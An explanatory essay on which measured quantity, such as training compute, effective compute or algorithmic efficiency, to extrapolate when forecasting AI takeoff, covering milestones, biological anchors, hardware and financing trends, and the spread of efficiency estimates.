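# Which measured quantity to extrapolate when forecasting AI takeoff

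## What a forecast from a trend line needs

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from being roughly as useful as humans in research to being far more useful, and the shorter that period is, the faster the takeoff. Many forecasters estimate when takeoff will begin and how fast it will be by extending a trend. They choose a quantity with several years of measurements, such as the computing power used to train AI models or the revenue of AI companies, and project its growth until it reaches a level that they take to mark the change. This quantity is called the forecasting variable.

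One reason to extrapolate from a trend is that expert opinion is an unreliable guide. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a small research group called the AI Futures Project, cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation, although the two descriptions mean nearly the same thing. The group's best guess is that forecasts from quantitative trends have had a better record than intuition alone, though its members still use judgement to adjust their own model's output.

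### Takeoff and its milestones

Writers have chosen different start and end points for takeoff. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the calendar time from a roughly human-level system to a strongly superintelligent one. Tom Davidson, in a report on takeoff speeds for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, started earlier, at AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by economic value in 2020), and ended at 100%. Davidson thought the larger disagreement was about the period before human-level AI. The two definitions can give different takeoff lengths for the same forecast. Davidson's median estimate was three years from 20% to 100%, and he thought that getting from there to superintelligence would probably take less than another year.

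The date of a takeoff depends largely on how far today's systems are from doing AI research unaided, while its abruptness depends on what happens once they can, particularly whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, takeoff length depends most on how quickly AI gains "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions and at selecting and interpreting experiments. Two of the group's forecasters, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, disagree about that rate. Lifland found that replacing Kokotajlo's value with his own lower one, and changing nothing else, lengthened the time from automated coding to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

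When takeoff starts and how fast it goes may be correlated. In the group's model, an early start tends to go with a fast takeoff because some of the same parameters drive both. Kokotajlo is unsure this is right, and has suggested that a late start might bring an extremely fast takeoff because vast amounts of computing power would have accumulated by then.

A forecast also needs a milestone, the event whose date it predicts. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, the interviewer asked why the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* had superhuman AI arriving so soon. Lifland replied that the answer depends on the milestone. The group uses several milestones.

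A leading company has an Automated Coder if it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. More precisely, the AI would match the output of the company's whole coding staff working without AI, while using at most 5% of the company's computing power. People would still decide which experiments were worth running. A Superhuman AI Researcher would make those decisions too. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

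Both of these milestones concern work inside an AI company. The group also defines a broader milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system meets this standard if, with a large technology company's resources and three months of preparation, it could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. Superintelligence comes later, when AI's lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. The group acknowledges that its model converts skill at AI research into general skill only very roughly, so its dates for the broader milestones involve more guesswork.

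### The four parts and the date formula

With a milestone chosen, a trend forecast has four parts: the present value of the variable, its growth rate, a threshold value that the forecaster assumes to correspond to the milestone, and an assumption that the growth rate will hold until the variable gets there. If the variable multiplies by the same factor every year, which is what exponential growth means, the date follows from one line of arithmetic:

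time to milestone = log(threshold value / present value) / log(growth factor per year)

The numerator is the logarithm of the factor separating the current value from the target, and the denominator is the logarithm of the factor by which the quantity changes in one year. The logarithms can have any base, as long as both use the same one.

As an invented example, suppose AI agents can now finish tasks that take a person 10 hours, and a forecaster sets the threshold at 10,000 hours, about five years of full-time work. The threshold is 1,000 times the present value. If task length grows tenfold each year, the formula gives log(1,000) / log(10), or three years.

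Forecasters often state growth as a doubling time, the number of months in which the variable doubles. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, originally estimated that the length of task AI agents can finish doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* converts this to a factor of about 3.3 a year and discusses METR's 2026 revision, which put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. The factor of 1,000 in the invented example is about ten doublings, which would take almost six years at seven months each, instead of three.

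Charts of these trends usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. Each factor of ten is one order of magnitude, and the time to reach a given level is the distance in orders of magnitude divided by the speed in orders of magnitude a year. Davidson estimated the length of a takeoff this way, using effective compute. This measure multiplies the computing power spent on training by improvements in algorithms. The distance between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them was about 4 orders of magnitude, and the speed was about 0.5 a year, which gives eight years. Some variables, such as the logarithm of a language model's prediction error, are already logarithms, so a forecaster divides the remaining gap by the yearly change without converting either.

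The AI Futures Project's December 2025 revenue forecast illustrates all four parts. Leading AI companies had combined revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing by a factor of 4.1 annually. The threshold was $100 trillion a year, roughly the output of the world economy. Reaching it required 5,000-fold growth, which would take about 6.0 years (log(5,000) / log(4.1)). The forecast was therefore the end of 2031, provided that growth kept up.

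Of the four parts, the present value and the past growth rate come from data, though sometimes from poor data. The threshold value is a judgement. The AI Futures Project says of its own revenue forecast that nobody knows what level of revenue would count as the arrival of general AI. On task length, Kokotajlo asked whether an AI that reliably finished one-month tasks would be enough to fully automate coding, or whether it would have to finish 100-year tasks. Those lengths differ by a factor of 1,200, a gap that would take about three years to cover at tenfold annual growth and about six at the older, slower rate.

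Assuming that growth will continue is also a judgement. As a rule of thumb, the group expects a trend to last about as long again as it already has, so a six-year record would support a forecast of about six more years. Limits on chip production, investment or energy could slow a trend, and AI that speeds up its own development could accelerate it. These corrections can outweigh everything else in the forecast. Davidson's estimate of takeoff length rose from eight years to about 12 when he replaced the simple calculation with a simulation that included more of the bottlenecks. It then fell to about five when he added AI's effects on research and the economy.

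### Two stages of training

Developers make an AI model in two main stages, and several forecasting variables reflect only part of that process. In the first stage, pretraining, they train the model to predict text across a very large body of data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes the resulting model as a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, and regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining yields. Pretraining loss is the model's average error in predicting text held back from training, so a lower loss is better.

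Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. Developers set the model tasks, score its attempts and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at Anthropic, writes that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful and honest assistants, among other skills. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* credits reinforcement learning with the dramatic gains in mathematical reasoning and independent software work in OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5.

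Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A forecaster who followed loss alone would have recorded almost no progress between them. Benchmark scores and task length reflect both pretraining and reinforcement learning, because evaluators measure them on the finished model. Whether effective compute also reflects both depends on how researchers estimate the gains from better algorithms. If they use pretraining alone, their figure leaves out whatever reinforcement learning added.

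### From money and chips to economic growth

The variables in common use lie along a chain of causes. Companies spend money on chips, and the chips perform the arithmetic operations that make up training compute. Better algorithms get more out of each operation, and effective compute counts that improvement as if it were additional hardware. Davidson writes effective compute in the largest training run as a product:

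effective compute = software quality × operations per dollar × dollars spent

The terms multiply, so their growth rates add. More effective compute lowers pretraining loss. After reinforcement learning, a model with lower pretraining loss generally scores higher on benchmarks and can finish longer tasks.

The chain then splits into two branches. Inside the AI companies, researchers use the models to get more done. The factor by which AI speeds them up is called uplift, and enough uplift raises the pace of progress, which is the rate at which AI capability improves. Outside the companies, customers pay to use the models, which brings in revenue and, if AI takes over enough work, speeds up economic growth. Neither revenue nor research speed-up is a step toward the other. A company can speed up its research with a model it never sells, and revenue can rise because more firms adopt a model that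 has not improved.

Each branch also feeds back to the beginning of the chain. Faster research produces better algorithms, and revenue pays for chips. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, investment adds to effective compute, effective compute determines which tasks AI can automate, and automation raises output. Part of the extra output then goes back into AI development. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calls this a powerful feedback loop in *Announcing GATE*.

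Neighbouring variables on the chain can have very different values at the same moment. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), investigators with access to the company's internal evidence judged how far AI was accelerating its research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, they found that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast over the preceding year as in the year before. Cotra then worked backwards. Algorithms are only one contributor to effective compute, so if they alone account for the doubling, they must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times once the uncertainty about AI's share is included. Researchers' labour, in turn, is only one input to better algorithms, since ideas need testing and tests need compute. Cotra assumes that labour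 and experiment compute matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

On that assumption, with experiment compute held fixed, speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of two to three requires speeding up labour by a factor of four to nine. Cotra raises the labour figure to about ten for the present day, because the easiest discoveries are made first and each new one takes more work. The same company could therefore have a pace of progress of 2 and an uplift of 10 in the same month. The figure of ten is sensitive to the equal weighting, which is a simplification. Outsiders also cannot check much of the case for the doubling itself, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

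### Trend stability and causal closeness

Trend stability is how well a variable's past growth rate has predicted its later values. Researchers can test it by fitting a curve to the early part of a record and checking it against the rest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves on four measures of capability by how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, so the older growth rates had become too low. A sharper break appears in figures that OpenAI published in November 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that log-perplexity, a form of pretraining loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Extending the earlier line would have underestimated the later rate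 of decline by a factor of about seven.

A variable is causally close to the milestone when few uncertain steps lie between them. Coding uplift is close to the Automated Coder, since both concern how much of a company's programming AI can do. Training compute is far from it, because a forecaster has to estimate how much algorithms will add to the compute, and then what share of real work the resulting models could do. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) singles out these two uncertainties in a model that goes from effective compute to the automation of AI research in few steps.

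## Training compute

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. How much compute a developer can use to train one model depends almost entirely on money, chips and time. Ajeya Cotra based the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s on training compute.

### Counting the operations

A language model consists mostly of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and it reads text in units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. In training, the chips also work backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. This gives a rule of thumb:

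training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and this rule counts only the active parameters.

Companies often keep the size of their models secret, so outsiders also estimate compute from hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the length of the run, each chip's peak speed and the fraction of that speed the chips achieve. Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that one common Nvidia chip peaks at 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second and that developers get 15% to 35% of this in pretraining. At 25%, the run in the example would take about 27 million chip-hours, or 56 days on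 20,000 chips, and would cost about $54 million at $2 per chip-hour.

Hardware estimates are less reliable for reinforcement learning because the model spends much of its time generating attempts and the chips run further below their peak speed. The estimates also depend on the number format. Denain and Wu estimate that the same chip performs about 50% more operations in the same time when it uses 8-bit numbers, so two runs with equal FLOP counts can use quite different amounts of hardware.

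### Growth and its causes

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026. That is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval is four- to sixfold. Epoch AI also measured growth of 4.4 times a year since 2010 across AI models generally.

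Most of the growth comes from spending. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 1.49-fold a year. The product of the two is 5.2, close to the measured total. Some of the extra cost pays for longer runs, because a company that trains for 1.4 times as long on the same chips pays about 1.4 times as much. Epoch AI found that training time has in fact grown by about that factor each year since 2020. Dividing it out leaves a factor of 2.5 for using more hardware at once:

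5.2 ≈ 2.5 (more hardware) × 1.4 (longer runs) × 1.49 (performance per dollar)

More hardware accounts for a little over half of the growth in training compute, measured in orders of magnitude. Better chips account for about a quarter and longer training runs for a fifth. This split is rough because the three rates cover different periods. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs.

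Forecasters had good reasons to use training compute. They can measure it in the same unit for a vision network from 2010 and a chatbot from 2025, whereas few tests suit both. Epoch AI's records run from about 10^14 FLOP for the earliest of those networks to about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run, and growth over those twelve orders of magnitude has been unusually steady. Compute is also related to training results in a known way. Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that a model's training loss falls predictably as its size, data and compute increase.

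Forecasters can also partly predict future compute from investment plans. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, which means that much of the hardware for 2028 is already on order or under construction. Meta's Hyperion site, for instance, should have the capacity of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028, more than twice that of the largest known data centre today. Benchmark scores and revenue have no comparable schedule.

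The training compute record is less reliable for recent models than the long straight trend line suggests. Epoch AI acknowledges in a footnote to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025.

### The threshold problem and biological anchors

A forecaster who extrapolates training compute also needs to estimate how many FLOP are enough. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts that Open Philanthropy asked Cotra in 2020 to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra looked for a threshold in biology, the only known source of human-level intelligence. The milestone was transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

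The method starts from an estimate, uncertain by several orders of magnitude, that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second. A person reaches the age of about 30 in 10^9 seconds. If training a machine takes as much computation as a brain performs in that time, it requires about 10^24 FLOP. The requirement would be higher if machines learn less efficiently than children.

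At the other extreme, a developer might have to repeat the work of evolution. Cotra estimated that the nervous systems of all animals alive at an average moment together perform about 10^25 operations a second. Multiplying that by the roughly 10^16 seconds of evolution since the first neurons gives 10^41 FLOP.

Most of the weight went to anchors between these two. For several of them, Cotra imagined a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain, and used the scaling behaviour of existing networks to estimate how many training examples it would need:

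training compute = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

The middle term is hard to estimate. If the network can learn from examples that last a second, as in predicting the next word, training takes comparatively little compute. If it can learn only from the outcome of a year-long project, each example takes about 30 million times as much. Cotra therefore used short, medium and long versions. Another anchor based the number of parameters on the amount of information in the human genome.

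Cotra then assigned a probability to each anchor. Epoch AI reports that the anchors together received 90%, with the remaining 10% covering the possibility that all of them were far too low. This gave a probability distribution over the compute needed, which Cotra compared with the compute a developer could afford in each future year. Cheaper chips and larger budgets raised the affordable amount, while better algorithms reduced the requirement. The forecast centred on the 2050s, a date that no longer seems plausible according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.

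The lowest and highest anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart. At fivefold growth a year, compute would take about 24 years to cover that distance. If budgets stopped growing and only performance per dollar improved, at its recent rate, it would take about a century. The steadiness of the trend does not narrow this range, because the uncertainty is in the threshold. Training Grok 4 used about 500 times the unadjusted childhood figure, which rules out the simplest reading of the lowest anchor but not the others.

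### Where a company's compute goes

Cotra's approach requires a single training run to be large enough. This matched developers' practice fairly well in 2020, when nearly all the computation behind a model went into pretraining. According to Epoch AI, pretraining still made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Since then, developers have come to rely on reinforcement learning, synthetic data written by other models, and distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. Some of the computation for these methods takes place outside the run that produces the finished model, so counting only that run leaves it out.

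The final run is also a small part of research spending. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. The shares were 22.6% and 12.3% for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that published their accounts when they listed on the stock exchange. These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of the operations performed. Three companies are a small sample, but by these estimates all three used most of their research compute for something other than final runs.

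Inference, which means running finished models, takes another large part of compute because companies use it to serve customers. Epoch AI, drawing on reporting by The Information, puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $2.7 billion for inference and $4.1 billion for research and development compute. These uses compete for the same chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies choosing between pretraining, later training and inference, and reports that they favored the other two over pretraining in the year before GPT-5. They did so because they could not scale up pretraining and also run the experiments and inference they wanted. They also lacked enough chips in one place for a much larger run.

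A company's total compute can grow quickly while its largest training run hardly grows. A forecaster who tracks only the largest run would conclude that the inputs to AI progress had stalled, even though the company was spending more each year on finding better methods.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company uses for training. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, used less than 10^26 FLOP each, some far less. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain to better algorithms. He added that progress could speed up further as AI takes over more algorithm research, even if training runs do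 not get much larger.

The ceiling that McCandlish gave for most Claude models is low compared with the trend. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model to exceed 10^26 FLOP. If the largest training run grew fivefold a year from that level, it would have reached about 2 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, or 20 times McCandlish's ceiling.

The trend in the largest runs may still be continuing, because McCandlish's statement covers most of the year's models without a figure for any one of them. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) reports McCandlish's clarification that the totals include reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply on the same page that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov had previously guessed that the company's Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP,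 and now thinks that several of them probably used less than 10^26. Much of what the public knows about closed models comes from outside estimates like these, and an error of threefold or more equals at least eight months of growth on the trend.

The disclosure counts more against the idea that a FLOP threshold can identify the most capable models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, reports that Kaplan made the same point more generally that day. He wrote that algorithms had improved so fast that total training compute is now a much worse indicator of a model's ability than pretraining loss. In future, a developer might even stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use a lot of it.

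Anthropic has a stake in how regulators use training compute. California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses 10^26 FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models, and since June 2026 the company has proposed lowering such thresholds to 10^25. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. The disclosure seems unlikely to be an attempt to escape regulation, though it does advertise the company's efficiency.

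### Money, power and chips to 2030

Investors have so far been willing to pay for growth. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a programme of data centres and chips that Anthropic announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. It concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit, but much of that debt depends on promises by Broadcom and Google to cover part of the losses if payments stop. Lenders charged 8.5% interest instead of 5.75% on the part of the chip loan that lacks such support and ranks last for repayment.

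Power at OpenAI's data centres has also grown, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. A gigawatt would supply roughly a million American homes. Sites that already have a large grid connection and permits are scarce, and Anthropic's programme spreads 1.43 gigawatts over five of them. Splitting capacity across sites gets it built sooner but makes a single very large training run harder to organise.

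Chip supply is growing more slowly than the leading companies' demand. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The world's total AI compute tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's grew about fourfold. OpenAI was able to grow faster than the total because it and Anthropic together used only about 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If the two companies' compute quadrupled each year while the world's total tripled, their share would pass 80% within five years. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, expects the two companies to control more than half of the total by 2028.

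After that, their growth would depend on the world's production of chips. Epoch AI calculates that for them to keep growing fourfold a year, investment in AI hardware and data centres would have to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Doubling alone would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' investment for 2026 at nearly $700 billion, which was not enough to meet demand. Epoch AI thinks investment could grow this fast only if AI dramatically sped up the economy, which would mean takeoff had already begun.

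Longer runs will soon contribute less to growth too. When chips and algorithms improve quickly, a company that starts training later can overtake one that started earlier, so runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold growth would fall to about 3.6-fold unless companies added chips faster. A company could keep its largest run growing by diverting compute from experiments, but only until almost none was left to divert.

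*Trends in AI* nevertheless describes the growth in training compute as likely to continue through 2030, which is more confident than the group's own analysis of chip supply seems to justify. Four more years of fivefold annual growth would make the largest run 625 times bigger. If runs grew only as fast as chip sales, at 2.5-fold a year, the largest would be 39 times bigger. The two projections differ by 1.2 orders of magnitude, which is small compared with the 17 orders of magnitude between Cotra's lowest and highest anchors.

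## Effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute

A developer today can train a far better model with 10^25 FLOP than anyone could have trained with that budget in 2020. Effective compute is the compute that a developer would have needed, with the algorithms of some reference date, to match the model it actually trained:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since the reference date

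*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If developers can match last year's model with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Most estimates also count better training data as an algorithmic gain.

Suppose physical compute grows 4.5-fold a year, slightly less than the fivefold growth Epoch AI measured, and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold. Effective compute then grows 4.5 × 3 = 13.5-fold a year, or 1.13 orders of magnitude, and would reach a threshold six orders of magnitude away in 5.3 years. Physical compute alone, growing 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, would take 9.2 years. Cotra's biological anchors forecast underestimated how fast algorithms were improving, which may have made its median date more than a decade too late.

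### How researchers estimate efficiency

Researchers compare the training compute and measured capability of models released at different dates. The simplest method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least compute, and fit a line to the decline in required compute over time. Other researchers fit an equation relating capability to compute and date across all the models, then use it to calculate how much compute would give the same result a year later.

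*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, is the source of the standard historical estimate. They fitted an equation to data from 103 transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, and 127 models of other types. They measured capability by the error in predicting text. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, so efficiency grew 2.8-fold a year and about 22,000-fold in total.

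This estimate is often used but very uncertain. With updated data, its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho accepts that this is false and reports an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that the true rate could be up to nine times slower.

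Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a capability score stitched together from 38 benchmarks instead of prediction error. Their equation was:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the capability gained from extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family differ in size but share a training method. Using natural logarithms, k averaged 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same rise in capability from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much compute, so efficiency grew about sixfold a year.

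The result depends heavily on k. Estimating k from the Llama 2 family alone gives fourfold growth, while estimating it from Llama 3.1 alone gives twentyfold. Extra compute seems to have helped the Llama 3.1 models less, so the estimate of software's share of the industry's progress is higher. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the twentyfold figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

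Both equations assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Most innovations improved efficiency less than twofold. At this scale, a modern transformer with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the design that transformers replaced.

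However, the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew with scale. It was 29-fold at a more demanding level of performance. Extrapolating the two curves to about 10^22 FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, gave a 352-fold advantage. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, multiplied the gain by 3.7 at that scale, and the remaining innovations multiplied it by 2.6. The total gain was about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Transformers and Chinchilla scaling, the two changes whose benefits depend on scale, accounted for 88% of it in orders of magnitude. The 2024 study had estimated that transformers contributed only about a fifth of the total gains, but noted that this might be too low if they also made it easier to use more compute.

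If gains from better algorithms depend on scale, their measured growth rate depends on which old algorithm researchers compare against. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains ever larger transformers of one modern type, changing only the compute. Efficiency appears to rise 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but it is always twice that of an ordinary transformer, so the growth rate measured against that baseline is zero. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that researchers who use an old reference point can mistake one innovation, applied at increasing scale, for a steady flow of new ones.

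The effective compute formula treats hardware and algorithms as separate contributions, but some efficiency gains depend on scale. If chip shortages slowed the growth of training runs, those gains would slow too. A forecaster who lowered only the hardware term would still predict too early a date.

The evidence for scale dependence comes from tiny models of at most 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figure extends the LSTM results by about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning. Recent experience does not fit the theory especially well. McCandlish credited better algorithms for much of the recent gain in Claude models, most of which used less than 10^26 FLOP. Ho observes that capabilities improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

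Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested the role of data directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They trained models on each combination of published training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. Newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer methods 3.7-fold. Using both improved it only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. They think the small scale of their experiments hid some of the gains from better methods, but that careful data selection may matter less for large models. They did not test synthetic data.

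### The spread between estimates

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) has the highest prominent estimate. Scher fitted separate lines at many levels of capability. Their weighted average is 60-fold annual growth, and their median is 16-fold. Lines like these are often fitted to a handful of models. In an extreme case from Ho, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with around a fifth of the compute, which implies annual growth of 5^12, or 244 million-fold.

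Scher was also measuring catch-up, which differs from progress at the frontier. Once one company has built a model, others can match it cheaply through distillation, but this doesn't make it cheaper to reach a level that no model has reached before. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier, while advances at the frontier came mainly from more compute. A forecaster predicting when the first transformative system will arrive should therefore give catch-up estimates little weight.

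Several estimates fall close to the historical one. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes lists three with halving times of six to eight months: the 2024 study's, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about fourfold a year, and an estimate of threefold a year from *The Price of Progress* (2025). Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because *The Price of Progress* measured what customers pay to run open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. That price can fall without any change in the cost of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year.

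Most of these figures leave out much of the progress in reinforcement learning and other later training. Ho's best guess with all training included is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. Lifland's best guess in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025) was 6.3-fold a year.

The table combines six estimates with physical compute growth of 4.5-fold a year.

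| Estimate | Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute growth (orders of magnitude per year) | Years to gain 4 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 1.57× | 0.85 | 4.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 0.98 | 4.1 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8× | 1.10 | 3.6 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1.43 | 2.8 |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | 10× | 1.65 | 2.4 |
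| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 60× | 2.43 | 1.6 |

The highest growth factor is 38 times the lowest, but the forecast times differ only about threefold because hardware contributes the same amount in every row. If physical compute stopped growing, they would differ tenfold, from 2 to 20 years. Uncertainty about efficiency therefore matters most for forecasts of a takeoff driven by software alone. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) simulated that case and found that learning the rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI progress could keep accelerating on fixed hardware, while learning all the other inputs together would resolve 24%.

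### What counts as the same level of capability

Effective compute is partly circular as a forecasting variable. Forecasters use it to predict capability, but they have to measure capability to calculate it, because every estimate of algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute is needed to reach the same level of capability.

Estimates of effective compute can differ by an order of magnitude depending on how performance is measured. Ho and a co-author estimated that early reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, improved on science and mathematics benchmarks as much as if they had used ten times more pretraining compute. Pretraining loss would not reflect any of that gain. But Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, often lack realism and sometimes contain errors. If developers train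 models to do well on such tests, measured efficiency rises faster than the models' usefulness in real work.

A new method can also do something the old one could not do with any amount of compute. The efficiency gain is then infinite, so effective compute has no meaningful value.

The AI Futures Project acknowledged the circularity in August 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that effective compute requires an underlying capability metric, and that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability seems increasingly problematic. The project's website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead of effective compute. The ECI is a single scale that Epoch AI fits to many benchmarks.

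Effective compute remains inside the model, which defines ECI as a linear function of its logarithm. The group chose the line to match the ECI of the time, 161 points, and its growth of 15 points a year:

ECI = 161 + (15 / g) × log10(effective compute / effective compute in August 2026)

Here g is the growth of effective compute in August 2026, in orders of magnitude a year. If g is 1.13, as in the earlier example, each order of magnitude corresponds to about 13 points. With Ho's tenfold efficiency growth, it corresponds to about 9. A forecaster who thinks a milestone needs 30 more points would predict two years either way at the current pace, but the implied increase in effective compute would be 2.3 orders of magnitude in the first case and 3.3 in the second.

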